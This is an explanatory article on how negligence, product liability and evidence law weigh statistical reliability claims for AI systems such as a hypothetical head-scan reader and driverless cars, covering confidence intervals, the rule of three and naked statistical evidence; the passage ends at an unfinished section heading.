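# How courts and liability regimes treat statistical claims that an AI system is safe

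## Negligence, product defects and how a safety figure enters a case

Civil liability is the law under which a person or company must pay for harm done to someone else. It covers artificial intelligence much as it covers brakes, drugs and surgeons, but defendants in AI cases very often have a statistic to offer. A carmaker being sued may show that its software crashes less often than human drivers do, and the maker of a diagnostic tool may produce a study in which the tool was right 98 percent of the time. Lawyers in the United States, the European Union and Britain disagree about how much weight such a reliability figure (the share of uses in which a system performs as specified) should carry once the system has failed and someone is hurt.

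In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that flags CT scans of the head that show bleeding in the brain. In testing, it classified 98 percent of scans correctly. A woman comes in after a fall, and the software marks her scan as clear. No radiologist looks at it until morning, and by then the bleed has permanently disabled her. She sues the hospital and the software's maker, and both reply that the software is right 98 percent of the time.

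### Negligence

Her most obvious claim is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the care a reasonable person or firm would have taken. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which a hospital is unlikely to contest with its own patient, and that it breached that duty by acting unreasonably. She must also show that the breach caused her injury, meaning that she would probably have escaped the injury without the breach and that the injury is not too remote a consequence of it. Finally, she must have suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate. *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (Smith, 2017) gives essentially the same elements for car crashes, where 99 percent of some 80,000 American verdicts from 2006 to 2015 involved a negligence claim.

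Most of the argument will be about breach. Against the hospital, the issue is whether a competent hospital would have let software clear a head scan overnight with no human check, and she will normally need a doctor to testify on that. Against the maker, the issue is how the company designed, tested and monitored the reader. A paper from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the example of a firm that tests an automatic braking system only on dry roads. Someone hurt in the rain could sue for negligence, because wet roads are a foreseeable condition of use. Even an excellent and accurate success rate on dry roads would not be a defense. The same reasoning applies to a scan reader tested only on images from one brand of scanner.

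How much care is reasonable? The usual American shorthand comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One of them, the Anna C, hit a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. The judge wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party that omits a precaution is negligent if

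B < P × L.

The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a radiologist's quick look at each scan the software has cleared costs $30, one cleared scan in 2,000 hides a bleed the radiologist would have caught in time, and the average loss from such a bleed is $400,000. Then P × L is $200, well above $30, and the hospital should have paid for the look. If the rate is one in 20,000, P × L falls to $20 and the look costs more than it saves. An overall accuracy of 98 percent is compatible with either rate, so it isn't enough to determine whether the hospital should have paid for the look.

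Hand put no figures into the formula. He also noted that the probability of harm varies with place and time, since a barge is more likely to do damage in a storm or a crowded harbor. Similarly, an average over every scan the software has read only roughly approximates the risk for an elderly patient on a busy night.

### Product defects

The patient may also bring a product liability claim against the maker. One advantage is strict liability, which means she does not have to prove that the maker was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. American courts recognize three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

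Smith points out that a legal defect is different from an engineering failure. A tire that explodes is not necessarily defective, since it may just have been old, and a design can be defective even if every component worked. So the missed bleed does not by itself prove a defect, and the maker could still be liable even though the software ran exactly as written.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from its intended design. Liability for these defects really is strict, so a manufacturer is liable even if it took care in production. Software fits the category badly because every copy is normally the same. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) identifies a few cases that could qualify, such as a mistake in distributing the software or a typing error that turns a 25 mph limit into 255. Brookings gives the example of a single car that leaves the factory with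 a prototype version of the braking code. If the hospital had received a corrupted copy of the scan reader, the 98 percent figure would be nearly irrelevant, because it would describe a different program from the one that read the patient's scan.

The plaintiff may be unable to find the bug. Some states therefore accept the malfunction doctrine, under which a court may infer a defect when a product fails to do what it is evidently meant to do, the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and other causes alone do not explain it. Texas generally refuses the inference. Robertson describes a 2022 ruling in which a federal appeals court, applying Texas law, agreed that a patient had not adequately alleged a manufacturing defect in a software-controlled pacemaker. A published miss rate probably helps the maker on this point. If an AI reader misses some bleeds even when it works as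 intended, one more missed bleed is weak evidence that this copy was broken. But the maker then has to defend the design that produces those misses.

A design defect is a flaw shared by every unit, and Robertson thinks most coding errors will end up in this category. Courts use two tests:

- Under the **consumer expectations test**, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. It comes from the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.
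- Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if a feasible alternative would have cut risk by more than it cost. This is the approach of the Third Restatement (1998), and Robertson calls it the majority one.

The risk-utility test resembles Hand's formula. It compares the design the maker sold with another it could have sold, so the patient's expert might testify that a slightly different alert threshold would have caught half the missed bleeds with a few more false alarms. An AI reader that beats most radiologists can therefore fail this test. Under the consumer expectations test, the maker's own publicity may matter more, since a hospital that has read "98 percent" in a brochure expects something close to that. The two tests differ less in practice, though. Robertson cites scholarship finding that states retaining the older consumer expectations test typically apply it in a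 way that amounts to risk-utility.

The third kind of defect is a failure to warn, which means giving inadequate instructions or information about a foreseeable risk. The maker could argue that it disclosed the error rate to the hospital. That defense is reasonable if the errors are spread more or less at random, but weak if the company knew that the software did much worse on small bleeds and disclosed only the average error rate.

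### Burdens, presumptions and defenses

In all of these claims the patient normally carries the burden of proof. She must show that her version is more likely true than not, a standard American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. It is much lower than the criminal standard. It sets how sure the judge or jury must be about this patient's case, so it is unrelated to the 98 percent, which is the share of correct answers across many patients.

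The 98 percent figure could affect her claim in three ways, depending on the legal effect a court or legislature gives it.

A *complete defense* defeats the claim. Suppose a statute exempted the maker of a scan reader from liability for missed diagnoses if the maker proved that the reader was more than 97 percent accurate. A maker that proved this would win even if the patient showed that a ten-dollar change would have saved her.

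A *rebuttable presumption* is weaker. The court must treat the reader as non-defective unless the patient produces evidence to the contrary. Under the federal rules of evidence, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the duty to produce evidence, not the burden of persuasion. Since the patient already has to prove a defect, a plain presumption for the maker may change very little. It matters more when the statute limits how she can rebut it, for example by requiring proof that the maker withheld test results from a regulator. Presumptions can also favor the injured person, as several in the European Union's new product liability directive do.

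When a safety figure is *mere evidence*, the judge or jury weighs it with the other evidence and may find it convincing or give it no weight. This is the default unless a statute or special rule provides otherwise. The Third Restatement treats even compliance with safety regulations the same way. A jury may consider compliance when deciding whether a product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a finding of defect.

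Few of these questions reach a jury. Smith reports that 3 percent of the roughly 4,000 motor vehicle injury cases that ended in federal trial courts in 2015 went to trial. Product claims are also harder to win than ordinary negligence claims, and they are expensive to bring because they require expert witnesses. In Smith's data, defendants won 53 percent of verdicts in motor vehicle product cases, compared with 35 percent in motor vehicle negligence cases. A good reliability figure may therefore have much of its effect in settlement talks, where each side is guessing how a jury would respond to it.

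### Where the figure comes in

A safety figure can enter the patient's case at four points: admissibility, breach or defect, causation and damages.

The first question is whether the safety figure is admissible. An American judge decides whether the jury will hear it by asking whether it is relevant to a disputed fact, whether it would mislead more than it helps, and whether the expert presenting it used a reliable method. A study of an earlier version of the software might be excluded. English judges usually try injury cases without a jury, so they more often admit such evidence and then decide how much weight to give it.

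A safety figure supplies part of P, the probability of harm, in Hand's formula for breach, and one side of the risk-utility comparison for defect. The maker can also use it to show that it tested the system properly. An injured patient may use it too, because a 2 percent error rate is evidence that the hospital knew errors would occur and had reason to plan for them.

Causation is a separate question about what would have happened without the software. If radiologists working at night miss the same sort of bleed one time in three, the hospital can argue that a human reader might have missed this one too. The relevant statistic for that argument is the human miss rate on comparable scans, not the software's accuracy.

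A system's reliability does not reduce compensatory damages, because the injured patient's care costs the same whether the system fails once in fifty cases or once in a million. The safety figure may affect how liability is divided between the hospital and the maker, since many states divide it according to fault, although Robertson notes that Ohio's highest court has kept comparative fault out of strict product liability cases. The figure may matter more to punitive damages, which American juries can award for conduct much worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. Many states require clear and convincing evidence for these awards. A sound testing record is a strong defence against such an accusation, but an internal memo with a worse figure than the brochure would be very damaging. English courts award punitive damages only in narrow classes of case.

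### Whose law, and whether software is a product

In the United States, tort law is almost entirely state law, as Robertson stresses, and the states differ enough in detail to make outcomes hard to predict. Federal courts hear many of these cases but apply state law. In the European Union, national law governs negligence, while a directive harmonizes product liability. In England, negligence is judge-made law, and strict product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented an earlier European directive.

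American courts have also had to decide whether software is a "product". If the scan reader is a service, the patient cannot use strict liability and must prove carelessness. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Code inside a car or pacemaker is fairly easy to classify because the car or pacemaker is the product. Software on its own is harder to classify, and according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically viewed it as a service.

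That view is weakening. Bexis (2025), on the Drug and Device Law blog, finds two approaches in recent rulings: some judges examine an app feature by feature, and others ask whether the app as a whole resembles a product. The results conflict. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two 2023 rulings, a California state ruling that Facebook is more like a service and a federal ruling that assessed social media platforms' functions one at a time. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the company agreed to settle in January 2026, which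 left the wider question open.

The next tests involve OpenAI. In February, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Murphy (2026) ordered the coordination of a group of California suits that allege ChatGPT caused psychological harm. The National Law Review counts twelve of them. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". In October the company was still arguing in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

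Legislatures may settle whether software is a product before the courts do. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the new European directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and that member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026. In America, a claimant who loses on that question can still claim negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Courts were then still deciding whether such features are products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes.

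## What "98 percent reliable" and a confidence interval do and do not say

In the hypothetical case, the hospital and the software maker both answer the injured patient by saying the software is 98 percent reliable. That figure has no meaning until someone says what it is a percentage of. The software might be right on 98 percent of scans or for 98 percent of patients, and a carmaker citing the same figure might mean 98 percent of trips or of miles.

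The choice of unit matters a lot. If failures are independent, software that misreads one scan in fifty will make at least one mistake for nearly 10 percent of patients who have five scans each, and a car that fails once in fifty miles will fail on almost half of all 30-mile trips. Human drivers do far better than that. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, puts the American road death rate in 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so 99.9999989 percent of miles passed without a death. Even so, 32,719 people died that year, because Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles.

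The same rate therefore causes more injuries as more people use the system. A hospital that uses it to read ten head scans a day can expect about 73 misreadings a year, and a thousand such hospitals can expect 73,000. Wider use does not change how Hand's formula treats a precaution that costs money every time, such as having a radiologist check each cleared scan, because the burden and the risk grow together. But it matters a great deal for a correction that the maker pays for once. Retraining the software for $2 million may cost more than the harm it prevents at one hospital but far less than the harm it prevents at a thousand.

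Sometimes the denominator is missing altogether. In January 2017 the federal car safety regulator reported that Teslas with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had 40 percent fewer crashes in which airbags deployed than earlier Teslas without it. In testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) pointed out that the regulator had not reported how many miles each group of cars had driven or whether the difference was statistically significant. Without that information, readers could not judge whether Autopilot had made the cars safer.

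### Which errors, out of which results

An overall accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it clears. Suppose the scan reader scores 98 percent on both, and 1 percent of 10,000 patients have a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alarm | 98 | 198 | 296 |
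| Software marks the scan clear | 2 | 9,702 | 9,704 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About a third of the alarms are right, so the false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are wrong) is 67 percent. The false omission rate (the share of negative results that are wrong) is about 1 in 4,850. The software gets 9,800 of the 10,000 scans right, which is 98 percent. A program that marked every scan clear would get 99 percent right, even though it would miss every bleed.

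The hospital's lawyer can honestly tell the jury that a clear result is wrong once in 4,850 times, and the patient's lawyer can honestly reply that the software misses one bleed in fifty, because both figures count the same two missed patients. The hospital's figure better fits the decision to let the software clear scans overnight, since a radiologist would have to check about 4,850 cleared scans to find one bleed. With the invented costs used earlier ($30 a look, $400,000 a missed bleed), P × L still comes to about $82, which is more than the $30 look, so the hospital should have paid for it. In a trauma unit where 20 percent of patients have bleeds, the same software would be wrong on one clear result in 197, and P × L would pass $2,000.

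Writers easily mix up these denominators. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a press release about mock jurors, defines the false omission rate as a share of all the AI's results instead of only its negative results.

A manufacturer can also test thoroughly for one kind of error and barely test for the other. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American federal judges, describes a home pregnancy test that its maker advertised as 99.5 percent accurate. The test had given 199 right answers out of 200, but only two of the 200 women were not pregnant. It was right about both, which is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false alarm rate as high as 78 percent.

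Results that the tester leaves out can matter as much. In a small experiment that Kaye and Stern also discuss, firearms examiners compared spent cartridge cases and made no mistakes in 75 definite answers. But they called another 157 pairs inconclusive, so they answered correctly in only 32 percent of the comparisons. A scan reader that rejects blurred images has the same problem, because its maker may not have counted the rejected scans.

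### The interval around the figure

Suppose the 98 percent comes from a trial in which the software read 1,000 scans and got 980 right. Another 1,000 scans would probably have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval is a range that allows for this chance variation.

The textbook method takes the observed rate and goes about two standard errors either way, but it can work badly for rates close to 0 or 100 percent. Statisticians often prefer a formula that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

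[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A system that succeeds in 980 of 1,000 trials has an observed reliability of 98 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 96.9 to 98.7 percent. The corresponding error rates run from 1.3 to 3.1 percent, so the highest error rate in the interval is more than twice the lowest. A regulator who wants protection against a lucky test result can require the lower confidence bound, 96.9 percent, to meet its threshold, instead of the 98 percent estimate.

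With 98 right answers out of 100, the interval would be much wider, from 93.0 to 99.4 percent. The effect of sample size matters for rare conditions. If only 50 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed and the software found 49, the maker can claim 98 percent sensitivity, but the interval runs from 89.5 to 99.6 percent, so the software could be missing one bleed in ten.

The 95 percent is the success rate of the method over many samples. If a thousand laboratories each tested the software on a fresh sample of scans and computed their own interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Kaye and Stern explain that the 95 percent is not the probability that the true rate lies between 96.9 and 98.7 percent, and they list federal and state rulings that got this wrong. The judges' manual is inconsistent on this point. In *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes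 on Confidence Intervals*, the lawyer Nathan Schachtman found incorrect definitions in other parts of the same 2025 edition, including the glossary to the epidemiology chapter.

In a trial of this size, the mistake barely changes the numbers. A statistician who began with no opinion about the software and computed a true probability range would get almost the same result. Reading "95 percent confidence" as a 95 percent chance that the system is safe is a far worse mistake, because the calculation doesn't involve safety. A program that got half of 50,000 scans wrong would be unusable in any hospital, yet its 95 percent interval would be less than one percentage point wide.

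A 95 percent confidence level is not a stricter version of the civil standard of proof. Bexis complained in 2007 that plaintiffs often treated it as one, and he called their argument "hogwash". They argued that the judge should exclude the defendant's experts because the experts insisted on 95 percent when the law requires 51.

*Apples and Oranges* (Kaye 1987) uses a dispute over a computer chip to show why a confidence level is not the civil standard of proof. A seller must prove that a chip lost on its way to a customer worked. The seller tests 100 chips from the same batch of 1,000, and 51 work. The law professor Neil Cohen had proposed that the seller should win only if the whole confidence interval for the share of working chips lies above 50 percent. Its lower bound is 42.8 percent, so the seller would lose. Kaye objected that the civil standard concerns how probable the seller's story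 is, given the evidence, while a confidence level is how often a method of computing intervals captures the true value over many samples. In a variant with a much larger batch, Cohen's approach would require at least 58 working chips out of 100. That keeps wrongful wins for sellers below 5 percent, but many sellers whose chips mostly worked would lose. Civil law usually treats a wrongful win and a wrongful loss as equally bad, so it has no reason to guard so heavily against wrongful wins for sellers.

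### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some makers can report no failures at all, just as some surgeons in the 1990s claimed zero deaths from keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule from the statistician James Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n.

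If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the rule of three, a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A scan reader that has caught 300 out of 300 bleeds could therefore still be missing about one in a hundred.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to make the same comparison for injuries.

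Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that such estimates rely on the normal curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which doesn't use the normal curve, and it matters little for the 5 billion figure, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance.

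Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. Kalra added in 2017 that safety would probably be easy to show once the cars were in wide use. Waymo's driverless fleet had covered roughly 270 million miles by mid-2026. The human benchmark also changes over time. Americans had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 rate, so a fleet that was safer than human drivers in one decade might not be in the next.

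Winkler and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds may backfire when used in a further calculation about what to do. Hand's formula is such a calculation. A plaintiff's expert who enters 3/n as the probability of harm is using close to the worst rate the data allow, and will usually overstate what the precaution was worth. Winkler and colleagues prefer that the analyst combine the data with everything already known about similar cases and state the uncertainty openly. In court, though, the two sides would probably disagree about what is already known.

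### What the interval leaves out

All these calculations account only for random error. Kaye and Stern criticize a 1989 federal appeals ruling in a birth defect case, in which the court thought that a confidence interval also allowed for mothers' selective memories of the drugs they had taken. The interval did not account for that bias, and a larger sample would not have corrected it.

The most common problem with tests of AI systems is probably that they don't resemble actual use. Researchers who built software to diagnose autism left borderline cases out of their data, and the software was less accurate on data that included them. Some developers of COVID-19 software used chest scans of children as examples of healthy lungs, so the software learned to recognize children. Kaye and Stern therefore want developers to test on data from a different source and to keep checking in case conditions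 change. A lawyer given a narrow confidence interval should still ask which hospitals and scanners the test scans came from.

Software updates cause a related problem, because the maker may have tested version 3 while the hospital was running version 5. The version 3 result is still some evidence about version 5, since most updates are small and engineers intend them as improvements. But an update can break something that used to work, and if the failures are rare, the maker may need to test an enormous number of new cases to detect the change.

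An average can also hide much worse results for one group of patients. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test scans were easy, and the software got 891 of them right. The other 100 showed small bleeds, and it got 89 of those right. That makes 980 correct out of 1,000, so the maker can truthfully advertise 98 percent, although the software fails on 11 percent of the scans most like the injured patient's.

The formulas assume that errors are independent, and software errors often aren't. If the 1,000 scans came from 100 patients with ten scans each, and the software got each patient's scans either all right or all wrong, the trial has only 100 independent observations. The interval should be the wider one, 93.0 to 99.4 percent. Dependent errors also make backups less useful. Two readers that each miss 2 percent of bleeds would together miss only 0.04 percent if their errors were independent, but two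 copies of the same program miss the same bleeds.

Selective reporting can make even a careful trial misleading. If a company runs twenty independent trials and computes a 95 percent interval for each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. If the company publishes only its most flattering trial, it may well be publishing one whose interval misses. The patient's lawyers should therefore ask for every test the maker ran, including the ones it abandoned.

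### After a failure

A reliability figure describes what to expect before anyone knows the outcome. By the time of a lawsuit there is usually more evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Kaye and Stern give it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

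Suppose a car with automated steering swerves into a barrier. The owner blames the software, and the maker says the driver pulled the wheel. In similar crashes, investigators have found one malfunction for every nine driver errors, so the prior odds of a malfunction are 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. If the software failed ten times less often, the odds would be 1 to 90, or about 1 percent. A low failure rate therefore helps the maker here, but only if it is low compared with the rate of driver error. If drivers almost never made that error, even very reliable software could be the more likely cause.

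Then an engineer reads the car's log and finds a fault code that appears in 95 percent of crashes caused by a malfunction and 0.1 percent of other crashes. The likelihood ratio is 950, so the odds of a malfunction rise to 950 to 9, a probability of 99 percent. For the software that fails ten times less often, they rise to 950 to 90, or 91 percent. The owner easily meets the civil standard on this point in both cases. The failure rate matters more when the evidence is weaker. If the evidence were instead a passenger's vague memory that the wheel moved by itself, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the two probabilities would rise only to 25 and 3 percent.

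In the hospital case, the stored scan serves the same purpose as the log. If a radiologist can plainly see the bleed on the image that the software marked clear, the software misread it, regardless of its 98 percent record. The patient must still prove that a defect or someone's carelessness caused the misreading.

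## Statistics about a group as proof in a single case

In the example of the swerving car, the calculation used both the software's failure rate and the fault code in the log, and each shifted the odds. Courts have often refused to treat the two alike, because the fault code comes from the crash in dispute and the failure rate describes other cars on other days. Lawyers use the term *naked statistical evidence* for a figure about a whole group offered without any evidence about the event itself. American lawyers usually cite a case about a bus when they argue against relying on such evidence.

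### The bus and the rodeo

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour and forced her into a parked car. She could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". The Rapid Transit company had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. One of its buses was scheduled to leave Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute run, so it should have been on the route then.

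In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Spalding (1945), writing for the state's highest court, upheld the trial judge's directed verdict for the company. A private or chartered bus could also have used the street. Even if the "mathematical chances" somewhat favored the plaintiff, the evidence had to produce "actual belief" in the judge or jury. Spalding took two comparisons from an earlier Massachusetts case. If colored cars outnumber black ones among this year's models, a jury still isn't entitled to find that an undescribed car was colored. Nor can it conclude that a particular man died of something other than cancer because most men do.

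The opinion contains no percentage, but the law professor Laurence Tribe supplied one in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). In his hypothetical, a blue bus hits the plaintiff, and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. If the civil standard means a probability above 50 percent, the plaintiff should win on that fact alone. Most lawyers think she should lose, and mock jurors tend to agree. One reason for unease about letting her win is that the larger company would have to pay for every accident involving an unidentified blue bus, while its smaller rival would pay for none.

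The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen sharpened the problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and no tickets were issued. The organizers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1 percent, so he should apparently lose. But then the organizers could sue all thousand in turn and collect from everyone, including the 499 who had paid.

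Defendants in AI cases may make the bus argument. Suppose the hospital has deleted the injured patient's scan, so nobody can check whether the bleed was visible on it. The maker might argue that its software's clear results are almost always right, so the bleed probably began after the scan. The objection to naked statistics is weaker against the maker than it was against the driver in Winthrop, because the patient has the burden of proof and the maker only has to stop her from meeting it. The objection would apply in full if a statute made reliability a defense that the maker had to prove.

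### Why a high probability may not be enough

One explanation still treats the civil standard as a simple probability. In *Howard v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), a federal appeals case about a customer who slipped on spilled soap, Judge Richard Posner considered a plaintiff hit by a bus who proves only that the defendant owns 51 percent of the buses on the road. A court may infer from the lack of other evidence that she either didn't investigate or found something that hurt her case, which lowers the probability that the bus was the defendant's. A court may draw the same inference against a carmaker that offers its fleet record (the pooled crash data of all cars running the same system) but does not produce the log of the car that crashed. Posner's explanation works less well for the rodeo, where no better evidence exists.

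Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that group statistics are inadequate proof because they lack a causal connection to the facts of the case. A witness who says the bus belonged to the defendant normally says so because it did. The defendant's share of the town's buses has no such link to the accident. A verdict based on that share would be correct only by luck, and Thomson thought a court needs something closer to a guarantee before it makes someone pay.

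A reliability figure is harder to dismiss on these grounds than a market share, because the code that misread the patient's scan also produced the results in the maker's trial. That link is weaker if the trial used a different version of the code or easier scans.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), rely on a different idea, which philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, an eyewitness would probably have said so, but the defendant would still have owned four-fifths of the buses. The 98 percent figure has this weakness too, because it would be the same whether or not the software had missed this patient's bleed.

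They think courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. A spectator at the rodeo who pays barely changes the proportion of gatecrashers, so if courts decided cases on that proportion, he would owe the money whether or not he had paid and would have no reason to pay. The argument applies only partly to a manufacturer, since careful engineering does improve a fleet's record. But a firm that could defend itself with an average would have little reason to fix a rare fault, because fixing it would hardly change the average.

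The main reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. An eyewitness who saw the bus in the dark is believable only because people in that position are usually right, which is also a fact about a group. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that the line between statistical and individual evidence is much less sharp than lawyers suppose. If witnesses in such light are right 70 percent of the time, a court that trusts them and rejects the 80 percent market share prefers the less accurate evidence. In a hundred accidents like Tribe's, holding the big company liable every time would produce 20 wrong verdicts, and never holding it liable would produce 80.

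DNA evidence is a hard case for both sides. It is persuasive because the profile is rare in the population, which is a statistic, and courts accept it readily. But a match is also sensitive to who left the sample, since a sample from someone else would almost certainly not have matched. The two sides disagree about whether courts should minimize the total number of mistakes or make liability depend on what the particular defendant did. Someone who wants only to minimize mistakes has no objection in principle to the blue bus verdict and will mostly want to know how reliable the 80 percent figure is.

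### Where courts accept group statistics

Courts rely heavily on statistics about groups when the injury itself carries no trace of its cause. A birth defect caused by a drug may look exactly like one that would have happened anyway. Experts then turn to *relative risk*, the rate of the injury among people exposed to the drug divided by the rate among people who were not. If the relative risk is RR, and the exposure only ever adds cases, the share of exposed cases that the exposure caused is

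(RR − 1) ÷ RR.

The probability that an exposure caused a particular person's injury passes 50 percent when the relative risk passes two. The federal appeals court in California adopted that threshold in 1995, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit over birth defects and the morning sickness drug Bendectin that the Supreme Court had sent back to it. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the families had to show that the drug had more than doubled the likelihood of the defects. The families lost because their experts could not show this.

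The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the same drug in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), where it threw out a jury's verdict for a girl born with a malformed hand. It gave the example of a condition that affects six people in 1,000 without a drug and nine in 1,000 with it. Six of the nine would have been ill anyway, so for any one of them the drug probably was not the cause. The court did not treat even a doubled risk as sufficient. Claimants also had to show that they resembled the people in the studies and exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty.

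Other courts are less strict about requiring a relative risk of two. New Jersey's highest court, in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), treated that figure as one piece of evidence among several and allowed an expert to combine a lower relative risk with the patient's own history. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that the formula can badly understate how often an exposure contributed to an illness, for instance when the exposure brings forward a disease that the person would have had later.

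The flaw matters a great deal for a system that is safer than people on average. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance. Automated cars avoid 70 of these but cause 20 new ones that no human driver would have had. The software therefore caused 20 of the 50 crashes that happened, or 40 percent, although a naive reading of the relative risk of 0.5 suggests that it is never to blame. A low overall rate is weak evidence about what caused a particular crash unless the maker can show that the software isn't introducing errors of its own.

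The UK Supreme Court considered a statistical defense of this kind under English law in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had worked in a factory that made steel drums, and she died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The factory's dust had raised her risk by 18 percent above the risk from the general air of the district, which implied a probability of only about 15 percent that the factory caused her illness. Her employer argued that liability required a doubled risk. The court still held the employer liable, because a special English rule for mesothelioma requires only that the defendant materially increased the risk. The justices also discussed ordinary cases, and several doubted that epidemiology alone could prove causation, even when it put the probability above 50 percent. Lord Rodger wanted some further evidence about the individual claimant.

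In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the United States Supreme Court allowed thousands of workers to use averages as evidence of the time each had worked. The workers, at a pork plant in Iowa, claimed pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The company had not recorded that time, so their expert used 744 video recordings to calculate averages of 18 minutes a day in one department and about 21 in another. The jury awarded the class $2.9 million. Justice Anthony Kennedy, upholding the award, wrote that a sample is a means to "establish or defend against liability", and that the class could use this one because each worker could have used it in an individual suit.

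A maker can quote the decision's words about defending against liability, but the court's reasoning does not help it much. The workers did similar jobs in the same plant, so the average was a fair estimate for each of them. The employer had also created the gap in the evidence by keeping no records. An AI scan reader's average covers both easy and difficult scans, and the maker or hospital usually controls the records.

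A small number of reports can also matter in court. Matrixx, the company behind the cold remedy Zicam, did not tell investors about reports that users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not matter. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, noting that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant. The case was about securities fraud, and the Court did not decide whether Zicam had harmed anyone. The ruling does not help a claimant who must prove causation in Texas, where *Havner* requires significant results. But it suggests that an AI company takes a legal risk if it sets aside a few alarming failure reports because its overall failure rate has not measurably changed.

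### When a maker may prove that nobody was hurt before

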